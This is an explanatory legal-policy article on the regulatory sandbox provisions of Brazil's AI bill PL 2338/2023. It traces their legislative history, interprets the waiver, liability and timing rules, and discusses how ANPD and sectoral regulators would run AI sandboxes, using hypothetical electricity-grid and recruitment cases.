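# Regulatory sandboxes in Brazil's AI bill (PL 2338/2023)

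## What is a regulatory sandbox, and what is Brazil's AI bill?

A regulatory sandbox is a time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets selected participants test something new under special conditions and supervision. Brazilian law calls it an "experimental regulatory environment". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the best-known early example in 2016, for financial products, and regulators in other fields and countries have since set up their own. Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei* means "bill"), would have Brazilian regulators set up sandboxes for artificial intelligence. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024. In early November 2026 it was still before the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, so its sandbox articles were not law and their wording could still change.

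### How a sandbox works

Regulators write rules with current technology in mind. Suppose a banking rule requires every new customer to sign a form in front of a clerk, to prevent fraud. A company that checks identity by video might prevent fraud equally well or let more through, but the regulator cannot find out because the rule keeps the company from trying. The regulator could refuse the company and learn nothing, or rewrite the rule for every bank in the country, relying largely on what the company claims about its own product. A sandbox lets the regulator proceed more cautiously by allowing the video check for, say, two thousand customers over one year and then looking at the fraud figures.

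For AI systems, the missing evidence is often about how the system behaves in use. A model that ranks job applicants may do well on its developer's test data but badly on applicants from a region that the data barely covered. A regulator that sees only the developer's documents will probably miss this problem.

Most sandboxes begin with a public call, in which the regulator announces a theme, the number of places, the length of the test and who may apply. Applicants describe their project. Some schemes offer a waiver of rules, which is a regulator's decision not to apply certain rules under its authority to a participant. Applicants to these schemes also name the rules that stand in their way. The regulator then selects participants, usually looking for projects that are new, ready to test and likely to benefit the public, from applicants who have thought about what could go wrong.

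During the test, the regulator and the participant work within limits they agreed beforehand. These typically cover how many people may use the product, what the participant must tell them, what data it must report, and what would make the regulator stop the test early. When the test ends, the participant either moves to the ordinary rules, with an ordinary licence if it needs one, or closes the project. A discontinuity plan sets out what happens then to the project, its users and their data. The regulator must also decide whether the results justify changing a rule. This is probably the easiest step to neglect, because the participant's business depends on settling its own exit, while the regulator has no comparable deadline.

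Some sandboxes waive no rules. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advises participants in its sandbox on how to comply, and data protection law applies to them throughout. Participants learn the regulator's view early, which can be very useful when the law is vague.

The word "sandbox" comes from computing, where it means an isolated environment in which a program can run without affecting the rest of the machine. A company can build one without permission. A regulatory sandbox often includes real customers or patients, so a failure can harm people, unlike a failure confined to a computing sandbox. The participant's legal position is also part of what the regulator is testing. A regulator may give participants an isolated technical environment with artificial data, but isolating the software does not settle which rules apply once people use it.

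A sandbox covers named participants for a fixed period and requires them to give the regulator evidence in return, whereas a permanent exemption typically covers a whole class of activity, with no end date or reporting requirement. But a regulator that keeps renewing the same participant's test has in practice granted something close to an exemption, without the public debate that an exemption would normally need.

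A sandbox gives its participants an advantage over competitors outside it, through both the waiver and the regulator's attention. Published selection criteria help with this problem. The evidence is also biased, because participants are volunteers who know the regulator is watching, and they are likely to behave better than the market will once a relaxed rule applies to everyone. A test that goes badly is therefore more informative than one that goes well. This bias is harder to fix, and a regulator can do little about it except loosen a rule gradually and keep collecting data afterwards.

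### The startup law of 2021

Brazil already has a general legal basis for sandboxes in two articles of Complementary Law 182 of 2021, the startup law. The law also covers subjects such as investment in startups and how the state may buy from them.

Article 2 defines a sandbox as a set of special, simplified conditions under which participating legal entities can receive temporary authorisation from sectoral regulators. The authorisation allows them to develop innovative business models and test experimental techniques and technologies. Participants must meet criteria and stay within limits that the regulator has set in advance, and the procedure must be simplified. Despite the law's nickname, the definition is not confined to startups. It covers legal entities of any age or size, including old banks and large hospital companies, but excludes individual inventors who have not formed a company.

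Article 11 allows sectoral regulators, alone or in collaboration, to suspend rules within their own competence for one regulated entity or a group of them. A regulator that does this must specify how it selects participants, which rules it suspends, and the duration and scope of the suspension.

A regulator can suspend only rules within its own competence, so the Central Bank can suspend its own rules but not those made by Anvisa, the health regulator, or Anatel, the telecommunications regulator. On the ordinary reading, it also cannot suspend an act of Congress, such as the General Personal Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD). A company with a medical chatbot that also takes payments might therefore need waivers from two regulators, or a joint programme of the kind Article 11 permits, and it would still have to obey the LGPD in full.

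Brazilian regulators could therefore run sandboxes before any AI law existed. These could include sandboxes for AI, since the startup law's definition does not exclude AI systems. The Central Bank, the securities commission (CVM) and the insurance supervisor (Susep) had already issued sandbox rules under their existing powers in 2020, before the startup law. The startup law gave sectoral regulators in general an express legal basis for sandboxes.

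ANPD, Brazil's data protection regulator, is a less obvious fit for the word "sectoral" because it regulates personal data in every sector of the economy. It began a pilot sandbox without waiting for the AI bill, so testing AI under a regulator's supervision is already possible without the bill.

### From the commission of jurists to the Senate vote

In 2022, the Senate appointed a commission of jurists to turn the AI bills then in Congress into a single draft. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a judge of the Superior Court of Justice, chaired it. In May 2023, Senator Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced a bill based on the commission's work, according to *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*, an article on the regional news site RedeGN. Article 1 of Pacheco's original text, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), said the bill set general national rules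 for developing, deploying and responsibly using AI systems, with the stated aims of protecting fundamental rights and ensuring that the systems are safe and reliable.

Pacheco's bill was one of at least four AI bills in the Senate in August 2023, according to RedeGN. The Chamber had already passed one of them, PL 21/2020. The Senate set up a temporary committee to examine the bills together. Senator Eduardo Gomes was its rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's report and usually rewrites the bill.

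Gomes rewrote the bill several times. According to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), he read out a revised report in July 2024, and the committee then postponed its decision. Another version followed on 28 November. Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights organisation, compared the drafts in *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* and concluded that the November version moved away from stricter obligations for high-risk activities and towards private interests. At the request of the National Confederation of Industry, Gomes had removed protections for workers, including those on mass layoffs and on workers' role in drafting reports about effects on fundamental rights. Data Privacy Brasil publicly opposed this weakening of the bill, so it is not a neutral source, but its account of what Gomes removed is specific enough to check against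 the drafts.

The committee approved the report in a symbolic vote on 5 December 2024, after the parties reached an agreement, according to Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024). By then senators had proposed almost 200 amendments. They filed another 45 for the debate in the full Senate and withdrew 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the remaining 31. The leaders of several parties, including the left-wing PT and the right-wing PL, had asked for separate votes on particular amendments, but none of these requests remained by the time of the decision.

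The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December, again by symbolic vote. In a symbolic vote, the presiding officer declares the result without counting individual votes, so the size of the majority is unknown. Senators who disagree can put their opposition on record, and four did, according to the Senado Federal record: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. On 19 December the Senate's staff attached a version revised for drafting, which is the Senate text. It differs in many places from the 2023 text, so a statement about "the bill" may be true of only one of them.

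### Banned, high-risk and other systems

The Senate text sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people's lives and fundamental rights, and the duties depend on the category.

The bill bans some systems outright, including autonomous weapons and systems that public authorities would use to score people on their social behaviour and unfairly decide who gets public goods and services. It also bans real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces, such as live facial recognition on a street, with exceptions for certain kinds of police and judicial work.

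High-risk systems are legal but carry the heaviest duties. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its use, such as selecting job applicants, admitting students, helping with medical diagnosis or controlling critical infrastructure, so the same model could be high-risk in a hospital but not in a video game. Anyone who develops or deploys a high-risk system must document it, test it and assess its impact on fundamental rights. Other systems face lighter requirements, although some duties, such as those on generative AI, do not follow the risk categories neatly.

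According to The Rio Times, an English-language newspaper, ANPD would coordinate the regulatory system under the bill, and fines would reach R$50 million (about $8.9 million). Fines of that size are one reason a company might want to test a high-risk system under a regulator's supervision first. The Rio Times also describes copyright as the most contentious part of the bill, because the Senate text would require companies to pay rights holders when they train commercial AI systems on protected works. Sandboxes have attracted much less attention, but a dispute over copyright can delay them because they are part of the same bill.

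### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025. Under Article 65 of the Constitution, the Chamber acts as the revising house. If it approves the Senate text unchanged, the bill goes to the president for signature or veto. If it amends the text, the bill returns to the Senate, which can accept or reject the Chamber's changes.

Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ordered the creation of a special committee on the bill in April 2025, through an *Ato da Presidência* (2025) of the Câmara dos Deputados. He chose Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a deputy from Paraíba who had been rapporteur of Brazil's tax reform, to write the report, and Luísa Canziani became the committee's chair, according to Congresso em Foco's *Regulação da IA avança*. Such committees normally have the equivalent of 40 plenary sessions to finish, though the Chamber can extend this period. This committee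 held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025).

Then progress slowed. In December 2025 the federal government sent Congress a complementary bill on the regulatory system that PL 2338 would create. *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2026), a paper from the Brazilian bar institute (IAB), discusses that bill. In June 2026 Ribeiro's report was still unfinished. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* (2026) reports that Motta ruled out a vote that week, and Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026) reports that he made further progress conditional on talks with the Senate. His caution is understandable because, under Article 65, the Senate could restore the old text after the Chamber had spent months on a new one without an agreement.

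Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by mid-July the vote had been postponed until after the October general elections. Ribeiro remained rapporteur during the campaign, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). The Senate news service's *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026) reported that the Chamber was still discussing the bill on 1 October, now with 37 other proposals attached to it for joint consideration.

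The elections ended with a runoff on 25 October. The AI bill was still in the Chamber on 5 November, according to Caldero's *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026), and no report of a vote on it had appeared by early December. Around then, the Chamber passed a separate technology bill, a competition measure that could bring Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules, as The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) explains. That bill, which readers may confuse with the AI bill, goes to the Senate next.

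A new Congress takes office on 1 February 2027. The Chamber's standing rules shelve many unfinished bills when a legislature ends, but not those that came from the Senate, so PL 2338 would carry over. The special committee would cease to exist, and if Ribeiro's report has not reached a vote by then, the new Chamber will have to decide who takes up the work.

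## What do the bill's sandbox articles say?

The Senate text covers sandboxes in Articles 55 to 57, a short section of its chapter on innovation. Article 4 (XVIII) defines the term, and Article 50 (IV) makes exclusion from sandboxes one of the penalties for breaking the law. Articles 50 and 55 to 57 have the same numbers and content in the committee's version of early December 2024, in Gomes's *Complementação de Voto*, so the full Senate did not change them.

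The bill's definition of a sandbox keeps the startup law's time limit, criteria set in advance and simplified procedure, and applies them to developing, training, validating and testing an innovative AI system. It also covers public policies that involve AI, so a ministry could use a sandbox to test a new way of screening benefit claims.

Article 55 describes the purpose more narrowly, as helping to develop, test and validate innovative systems, according to a specific plan, before they go on the market or into service. It is unclear whether a bank could use a sandbox to test a new business model built on an AI system it already sells, because the definition seems to allow this but the purpose clause seems to exclude it. Regulators would probably have to settle this in their own rules.

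### The duty to open sandboxes

ANPD and the sectoral authorities in the SIA, the national system that would join them, "must promote and authorise" sandboxes (*deverão promover e autorizar*). They can do so on their own initiative or at the request of entities that meet the requirements, and can cooperate with the private sector.

The duty would be hard to enforce because Article 55 sets no minimum number of sandboxes, deadline or budget. A regulator could have no sandbox after three years without clearly breaking the law. A qualified applicant also has no clear right to a place, because Article 56 leaves the procedures to the regulators and implies that they will have selection criteria. The most natural reading is that each regulator must run some kind of scheme but can choose whom to admit.

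Article 56 also lets regulators limit or stop a sandbox and issue recommendations. When they do, they must consider fundamental rights and the rights of consumers whom the test might affect, among other things. *Guia Referencial de Sandbox Regulatório* (2024), the federal government's handbook on sandboxes, presents experiments as a source of evidence for regulatory decisions. But Articles 55 to 57 do not require regulators to publish what they learn or to consider changing a rule afterwards, so a regulator could comply with all three articles and produce no such evidence.

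Sectoral authorities must give priority in sandbox access to micro and small companies, startups, and scientific, technological and innovation institutions, a legal category that includes public universities and non-profit research centres. These applicants must still meet the eligibility conditions and selection criteria. Medium-sized companies get no priority unless they count as startups. Read literally, this duty applies only to sectoral authorities, so ANPD could run a sandbox without giving small firms priority. ANPD and the sectoral authorities may create mechanisms to lower regulatory costs for the priority groups. Article 56 does not specify any, but lower fees or shorter reports seem to qualify.

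### What changed after 2023

Senator Pacheco's original bill, *PL 2338/2023* (2023), dealt with sandboxes in Articles 38 to 41.

| Point | 2023 text | Senate text |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises sandboxes | The competent authority | ANPD, as competent authority, and the sectoral authorities |
| Strength of the provision | "May authorise" | "Must promote and authorise" |
| Waiver of rules | No provision | Regulators may set aside rules within their competence |
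| Contents of an application | Innovation, expected improvements and a discontinuity plan, among others | Left to the regulators |
| Priority access | No provision | Small firms, startups and research institutions |
| What regulators weigh | Rights, and the security and protection of personal data | Rights, and "security and protection" |
| Harm to third parties | Participants remain liable | Participants remain liable |

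The wording changed from "may" to "must" between April and June 2024. Gomes's April draft still used "may authorise". The Institute for Technology and Society of Rio de Janeiro (ITS Rio), a research organisation, objected in its *Nota Técnica substituto PL 2.338/2023*, dated 8 May 2024. It pointed out that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes, and it proposed a duty for Brazil too. It also asked that startups and small and medium-sized companies get priority access, arguing that sandboxes can help new entrants compete with established companies.

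The next report, Gomes's June *Parecer* (2024), contained both the duty and the priority rule, in wording very close to ITS Rio's suggestion. Gomes gave no reason for the duty. He thanked ITS Rio only as one of dozens of contributors, so its influence is likely but not established. He did not adopt its request that the competent authority guarantee the money and administrative conditions for at least one sandbox. Without that guarantee, a regulator with no spare staff can treat the duty as an aspiration.

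Gomes wrote that he had strengthened the role of the sectoral authorities and created the SIA to reinforce their powers and coordinate them with the central authority's. Extending sandbox powers to the sectoral authorities fits that aim. He also explained the special treatment of small companies and startups as an incentive, in response to an earlier amendment that favoured small Brazilian firms.

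His June report does not explain why the list of required application contents was removed. Under the 2023 text, applicants had to describe what was new about their project and what it would improve, such as efficiency, safety or benefits to consumers. They also needed a discontinuity plan, with measures to keep the project operationally viable once the authorisation ended. Regulators can still require all of this in their own rules under Article 56. The removal matters mainly if a regulator's rules require little, because the law would then not guarantee participants and their users that anyone had planned for the end of the test.

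The 2023 text required the authority to consider the "security and protection of the personal data" that a project would process. From June 2024, the phrase ends after "protection" and no longer specifies what to protect. This looks like a drafting slip, and its practical effect is probably small because the LGPD applies to participants anyway.

Article 63 of the June draft also required the sectoral authority to set up a different kind of sandbox, to work out how commercial AI developers should disclose and pay for copyrighted material in their training data. This was the most disputed question in the bill. By December, Article 65 had replaced the sandbox with a direct duty to pay rights holders.

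The waiver of rules was added between June and December. Gomes's *Complementação de Voto* of 28 November lists seventeen main improvements to the bill, and none concerns the sandbox section. Judging by the descriptions in his December report, none of the 49 amendments from senators that he reviewed there would have changed Articles 55 to 57.

### Which rules a regulator could waive

Article 55 allows ANPD and the sectoral authorities, alone or together, to set aside "rules within their competence" for a regulated entity or a group of them. The wording in *Sandboxes regulatórios no Brasil* (2026), an article in a Brazilian public administration journal, confirms that the phrase comes from the startup law. The phrase is usually read narrowly, as covering only the regulator's own rules, but a broad reading would also cover statutory duties that the regulator enforces.

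The question matters most for ANPD, which enforces the LGPD and would enforce much of the AI law. The LGPD requires companies to report serious security incidents but lets ANPD set the deadline, which is currently three working days. ANPD could presumably give a sandbox participant ten days. It could waive the reporting requirement itself only under the broad reading, in which everything ANPD enforces is "within its competence".

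The narrow reading is better. A Brazilian agency normally needs clear authority from Congress before it can set aside an act of Congress, and a phrase this vague hardly provides it. The Senate text also provides separately for relaxing its own obligations. Article 73 requires the SIA to create simplified regimes that make obligations "provided for in this Law" more flexible in certain cases, including innovation and research in industry, public-interest projects and partnerships with research institutions. Article 73 would be largely redundant for sandboxes if each regulator could already waive the same obligations under Article 55.

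A sandbox participant might therefore get relief from the AI law's duties through Article 73 if its project fell within one of the listed cases, which Gomes widened in November 2024. But this route depends on general regulations from the SIA as a whole, so a single regulator could not grant relief to an individual applicant. Article 73 also covers only obligations in the AI law, so the LGPD's statutory duties remain in place on either route.

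Article 59 of the EU's AI Act allows sandbox participants, under strict conditions, to reuse personal data collected for other purposes to develop certain systems in the public interest. Articles 55 to 57 of the Senate text contain no similar provision, so a Brazilian developer that wanted to train a diagnostic system on old patient records in a sandbox would need an ordinary legal basis under the LGPD. In its comments on the 2023 text, ANPD supported the idea of sandboxes, provided they were designed to promote responsible innovation, and noted that the bill overlapped with the LGPD at several points.

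The Senate text also attaches fewer explicit conditions to a waiver than the startup law does. It does not require the regulator to state which rules it is suspending and for how long, although the definition's references to limited time and prior criteria suggest similar requirements. A cautious regulator would also follow the startup law's requirements.

### Testing that needs no sandbox

Article 1 of the Senate text exempts research, testing and development from the AI law until a system goes on the market or into service. Article 55 describes sandboxes as a place for testing systems before that point, so it is unclear why a developer would apply for one.

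The exemption does not cover testing "under real conditions". For example, a company that has built a model to look for tumours in chest X-rays can test it on archived images without complying with the AI law, though the LGPD still applies to the patients' data. Once doctors start using the model's output to decide which patients to see first, the test is probably under real conditions, and the company would have to comply with the AI law. The Senate text does not define the term, though the EU's AI Act defines it as temporary testing for the intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Without a definition in the bill, a developer cannot be sure whether the exemption covers, for example, a test in which doctors see the model's output but have instructions to ignore it.

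Gomes's reports explain how the exemption developed. The April 2024 draft exempted only testing and research on systems that did not reach the market. ITS Rio called this distinction arbitrary and wanted scientific systems to stay exempt after release, as they are in the EU. In November, Gomes broadened the exemption to all development before release, except testing in real conditions. He described this as a broad incentive to innovation and said the bill was mainly meant to regulate the use of AI systems. In December, Senator Mecias de Jesus proposed a further exemption for systems developed specifically for scientific research. Gomes rejected it because he considered the existing one broad enough. His reply does not really address ITS Rio's objection, which was about research systems that had already been released.

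Sandboxes can still help during earlier development. The exemption covers only the AI law, so a health company may need relief from Anvisa's rules even when the AI law does not apply. A company may also want a regulator's opinion on its design before paying for a full trial.

The AI law does apply to testing in real conditions, where a sandbox would be most useful. If regulators cannot waive the AI law's own duties, the company with the X-ray model must meet them inside the sandbox as it would outside. It would gain supervision, advice and possibly a waiver of health rules, but relief from the AI law itself would have to come from an Article 73 regime that does not yet exist.

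### Liability, fines and exclusion

Under Article 57, participants remain liable for harm their experiment causes to third parties. If the X-ray model misses a tumour because of a defect, the patient can sue the company even if Anvisa had waived one of its rules for the test. In June 2024 Gomes chose to leave civil liability for AI to the Civil Code and the Consumer Protection Code. The consumer code often makes suppliers liable without proof of fault, so a company could not rely on the regulator's approval as a defence.

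Article 57 of the EU's AI Act contains nearly the same rule on liability, but it also protects participants from administrative fines for breaches of the Act if they follow the sandbox plan and its conditions, and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws if the authorities responsible for those laws actively helped supervise the sandbox and gave guidance on compliance.

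The Senate text has no such protection against fines, probably because Brazil's drafters worked from an early European version. The liability article in the 2023 text closely follows the European Commission's 2021 proposal, including its Portuguese term for a sandbox, *ambiente de testagem*, which Brazilian law does not otherwise use. That proposal had the liability rule but not the protection against fines, which EU legislators added later.

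A Brazilian participant that breaches the AI law could therefore be fined up to R$50 million, even if it had followed the regulator's advice. This is unlikely for a company that behaved well, because regulators must consider good faith, cooperation and prompt correction under Article 50. Article 49 also allows ANPD and the sectoral authorities to make agreements with companies to remove legal uncertainty in administrative proceedings. A regulator might use such an agreement to reassure a participant, but both protections depend on the regulator's discretion. A company deciding whether to show a regulator its product's weaknesses would probably prefer the European rule.

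The duty to create sandboxes is also firmer in the EU. Each member state must have at least one AI sandbox at national level, alone or jointly with other states, and must give the responsible authorities sufficient resources. A 2026 amendment moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. Brazil's duty is broader, since it binds every sectoral authority in the SIA, but it has no deadline.

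Under Article 50, regulators can ban companies and public bodies from sandboxes, or restrict their participation, for up to five years. This penalty was already in the 2023 text. Regulators can impose it for any breach of the AI law, inside or outside a sandbox, after a procedure in which the accused can defend itself. They can also combine it with a fine. In December 2024, Gomes rejected an amendment to stop regulators from combining penalties for the same conduct, on the grounds that it was similar to earlier proposals.

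The exclusion covers sandboxes "provided for in this Law". An excluded company might therefore still enter a Central Bank sandbox based on the startup law or the bank's older powers. For a large company, losing access to sandboxes is probably a minor penalty compared with the fine. It could matter more to a startup that needs a waiver to test its only product.

### A two-year wait

Article 80 brings the law into force 730 days after publication, with two lists of exceptions. The bans in Article 13, the rules on general-purpose and generative AI, and most of the copyright section apply after 180 days. The sections on incentives and on small companies apply at once, as does the chapter on supervision, except for the penalties in Article 50. The sandbox section (Articles 55 to 57) is in neither list, so it would apply after the full 730 days. If the bill became law in mid-2027, the section would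 apply from mid-2029.

Most duties for high-risk systems would begin on the same day as the sandbox articles, so companies could not use the sandboxes to prepare for them. The timing may be an oversight, since the two neighbouring sections that also promote innovation would take effect immediately.

Regulators could still act during the delay. Article 48, in the supervision chapter, directs sectoral authorities to promote regulatory instruments such as sandboxes, and it would apply from publication. They could also keep using the startup law. However, the express duty in Article 55 and the bill's own waiver and priority rules would not apply until the 730 days had passed.

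The Chamber could correct the timing by adding the sandbox section to the list of provisions that apply immediately. In 2025 its agenda included a request for a public hearing on sandboxes under the bill, with guests from Anatel, the electricity regulator Aneel, the science ministry, the startup association ABStartups and Portugal's communications regulator. The Chamber has not approved any wording of its own.

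## Who would run the sandboxes?

Under the Senate text, the regulator that already supervises an economic activity would normally run AI sandboxes for it. Aneel, for example, would run them for electricity, and the Central Bank would run them for banking. ANPD would coordinate the system and run sandboxes for activities that have no regulator of their own. The bill does not settle which bodies count as sectoral authorities or what ANPD can do when it disagrees with one of them.

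### A coordinator without subordinates

Article 45 of the text before Brazil's National Congress authorises the federal executive to establish SIA. Its members would be ANPD, the sectoral authorities and two advisory bodies: Cria, a council for cooperation between regulators and civil society, and Cecia, a committee of experts and scientists. Neither advisory body would authorise sandboxes.

ANPD would issue general rules on AI. Each sectoral authority would issue and enforce rules for its own sector, consistent with ANPD's. For example, ANPD would set the general procedure for impact assessments, while Anvisa would decide which medical uses count as high-risk. Article 4 rules out any hierarchy between members of SIA, so ANPD could not order Anvisa to admit or reject a particular project.

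This division is not entirely clear because the bill does not define "general rules". If ANPD limited every AI sandbox to one year, it could call the limit a general rule, but Anvisa might reasonably object that Article 56 lets each regulator set its own sandbox procedures.

Where an economic activity has no sectoral regulator, Article 47 makes ANPD the residual regulator, with full powers to make rules, supervise and punish.

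Articles 45 and 74 leave it to the executive to list the sectoral authorities, which it has not yet done. Agencies such as Aneel, Anatel and Anvisa seem certain to be on the list. It is less clear whether ministries will be, since the definition of sectoral authorities covers federal bodies that regulate "governmental activity" as well as economic sectors. Only authorities that belong to SIA must open sandboxes, so a regulator left off the list could still open one under the startup law but would not have to.

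### What ANPD's opinion can achieve

Article 46 requires that ANPD be notified when a sectoral authority runs a sandbox involving AI, and allows ANPD to give an opinion on whether the sandbox respects the purposes and principles of the AI law. The article does not specify who must notify ANPD (presumably the sectoral authority) or when. Aneel, for example, could comply by notifying ANPD on the day a test began, which would be too late for ANPD's opinion to affect the design. The article also sets no deadline for the opinion and does not require anyone to publish or answer it.

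The bill does not say the opinion is binding, and without a hierarchy the sectoral authority could go ahead regardless. However, Brazil's administrative procedure law requires federal bodies to give reasons when they depart from official opinions, so Aneel would arguably have to explain its disagreement in writing. Anyone later harmed by the test could also cite ANPD's warning as evidence that the regulator and the company knew about the risk.

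ANPD would have stronger powers over the company itself. Under Article 50, it could take preventive measures, including a fine to force compliance, if it had evidence that the company might cause damage that is hard to repair. Under Article 12, it could order an impact assessment after hearing the company. ANPD could use these powers to obstruct or even halt a test that another regulator had approved, but it would probably do so rarely, because as coordinator it would depend on the other regulators' goodwill. Article 56 would let a regulator stop a sandbox, but since there is no hierarchy among the regulators, this most likely covers only sandboxes it runs itself.

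Agreements between regulators look more useful. Article 46 lets ANPD sign them with other SIA members to settle how they coordinate. The law professor Juliana Bonacorsi de Palma (2025), in *Opinião legal sobre a coordenação regulatória no PL 2.338*, suggests that such an agreement could allow one authority to observe another's sandbox. An agreement could also fill the gaps in the notification rule, for example by guaranteeing ANPD thirty days' notice and a written reply. But ANPD would need the other regulator's consent to any agreement.

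The notification rule would apply from publication, two years before the sandbox articles take effect. It would therefore cover AI sandboxes that sectoral authorities opened under the startup law during those two years.

### An AI system for the electricity grid

Suppose an electricity distributor wants to test a system that detects faults and reroutes power without waiting for a human operator. The system would probably be high-risk, since it controls critical infrastructure. If Aneel is on the executive's list, the distributor applies to Aneel under procedures Aneel has written. Aneel alone decides whether to authorise the test, and ANPD receives notice. A startup that built the software could also apply, and would have priority.

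Aneel could set aside its own limits on how often and for how long customers in the test area may lose power. Otherwise, a distributor close to those limits has little reason to let new software operate live switches. Aneel could not waive consumer law or, on the narrow reading of the waiver power, the AI law's duties for high-risk systems. If the switches used radio equipment that did not meet Anatel's rules, the distributor would also need a waiver from Anatel.

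ANPD's further involvement depends on whether the system processes personal data. A system that reads only voltage sensors in substations does not, so ANPD would act only as coordinator. If the system also used readings from household smart meters, the LGPD would apply, because those readings can reveal when people are at home. ANPD could then investigate and fine the distributor for misusing the readings, even if Aneel had agreed to that use. To avoid that conflict, Aneel and ANPD could run the sandbox together.

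If the system cut power to a hospital, the distributor would have to report the incident to Aneel, which could order the distributor to correct the problem. The reporting duty, in Article 42, would begin only once Aneel had set a deadline and defined which incidents count as serious. A serious leak of meter readings would require a separate report to ANPD under the LGPD. The distributor would remain liable for harm in both cases.

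When the test ends, Aneel's limits on outages apply again, and the distributor must meet them with the new system or go back to its old controls. The Senate text does not require a discontinuity plan, so Aneel would have to ask for one. The plan should ensure that enough operators can still run the network by hand. Aneel would also decide whether the results justified changing the limits for every distributor.

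### A recruitment tool

A startup's software for ranking supermarket job applicants would be high-risk under the Senate text, but Brazil has no agency that regulates recruitment. The Ministry of Labour makes rules about employment, so the executive might list it as a sectoral authority. However, Article 58 requires ANPD, the sectoral authorities and Cria to write guidelines on work "in cooperation with" the ministry, which seems to place the ministry outside the system.

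If the executive leaves the Ministry of Labour off the list, ANPD authorises the sandbox as residual regulator. The ministry would have no right to be told about the test, because the notification rule covers only sandboxes that sectoral authorities run. But it probably knows more about hiring than ANPD does, so ANPD could and should invite it to take part.

ANPD could waive few of the relevant duties, because most come from statutes, including labour law and laws against discrimination in hiring. The startup would mainly gain advice and supervision, which could still be valuable if, for instance, ANPD helped it check whether the tool gave lower scores to women who had taken career breaks.

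Personal data is central to this test from the start because the tool processes CVs, and the LGPD gives people the right to request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing. ANPD would therefore supervise the experiment while also enforcing the LGPD against the startup. A single office could handle both, but the startup would be showing its mistakes to the body that can fine it for them. The distributor in the first case could discuss its technical failures with Aneel before any data protection question arose.

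The choice of regulator becomes less certain if the startup also sells the tool to a bank. The Central Bank regulates banking, but it does not normally regulate how banks choose their staff. Under Article 47, the choice depends on whether an "economic activity" has a regulator, but the article does not specify whether that activity is the customer's business or the task the software performs. If it is the customer's business, the same tool could need different sandboxes for a bank, a hospital and a supermarket. The task seems the better test here, and it would leave the tool with ANPD.

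When the test ends, the startup can sell the tool under the ordinary rules for high-risk systems or withdraw it. ANPD would need to require a plan for the applicants' data and for people whom a faulty version had ranked too low. Deleting the data would not be an adequate remedy for those people, because the supermarket may already have filled the job. ANPD could reduce this problem at the application stage by requiring a recruiter to read every CV during the test.

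### What sectoral regulators have already tested

Several sectoral regulators have run sandboxes, though mainly on subjects other than AI. The Central Bank received 52 applications for its first cycle in 2021 and chose seven projects, mostly in payments and credit. CVM admitted its first participants the same year, and they tested digital tokens for securities and a market for the shares of small companies. In 2025 CVM created a simplified regime for smaller companies to raise capital, which partly overlaps with what the sandbox tested.

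Aneel adopted rules in 2021 that let distributors try new electricity tariffs on groups of customers. ANTT, the land transport agency, adopted general sandbox rules in 2022. Its first test began in March 2023 on the Rio–Santos highway, where overhead gantries replaced toll booths and drivers without an electronic tag had to pay afterwards. Many drivers did not know how to pay and received fines. Anvisa chose personalised cosmetics, which a company mixes for an individual customer, for its first sandbox.

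None of these projects was mainly a test of AI. ANTT's came closest, since cameras read the number plates of passing cars, but the agency was testing toll collection, not the recognition software. The project also showed the risk of leaving users poorly informed. The regulators have learned how to choose participants, suspend rules and watch a live test, but they have much less practice judging whether a model treats groups of people differently or becomes less accurate over time.

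Palma expects sectoral authorities to absorb their AI duties fairly easily because they can use their existing staff and procedures. She acknowledges that their capacity varies widely, and contrasts Anatel, which she considers fully capable of regulating AI, with bodies that are still building their expertise. Her optimism seems justified for the procedural side of running a sandbox, but an agency that has never examined an AI model would probably need outside technical help for its first test.

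### The dispute over ANPD's role

ANPD began arguing for a central role in 2023, with an analysis of the bill in July and a technical note in October. In *PL 2338* (2024), its May comments on Gomes's April draft, ANPD supported his plan for a mixed system in which one authority coordinates the sectoral regulators. It argued that it was the best candidate for that role because data protection, like AI, spans the public and private sectors, and ANPD already had experience regulating both.

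The April draft let the executive choose the coordinator, whereas the Senate text names ANPD. ANPD also seems to have shaped the definition of a sandbox. It criticised the April definition as vague and inconsistent with the startup law, and the Senate text closely follows its proposed replacement. ANPD wanted the bill to guarantee the coordinator financial and administrative autonomy and fixed terms for its directors, partly because the coordinator would regulate the government itself. But the Senate text mentions only technical and decision-making autonomy, and drops the financial autonomy included in the April draft.

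In a 2025 legal opinion for Data Privacy Brasil, Palma agrees that SIA needs a coordinator but rejects a single "super agency" for AI. She argues that no one body could know enough about uses as different as monitoring dams, reading clinical tests and controlling traffic, and that companies could capture a single agency more easily. She would limit ANPD's general rules to matters such as people's rights under the law, emergency safeguards and coordination.

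Her main worry about sandboxes is that ANPD and the sectoral authorities would hold the same power and could each write their own rules for using it. Companies might then shop around for the regulator with the easiest terms. She proposes that ANPD run a sandbox in any of these situations:

- the system is high-risk or poses systemic risk;
- the system cuts across sectors;
- there is no sectoral authority;
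- ANPD wants to learn from the test or improve its general rules.

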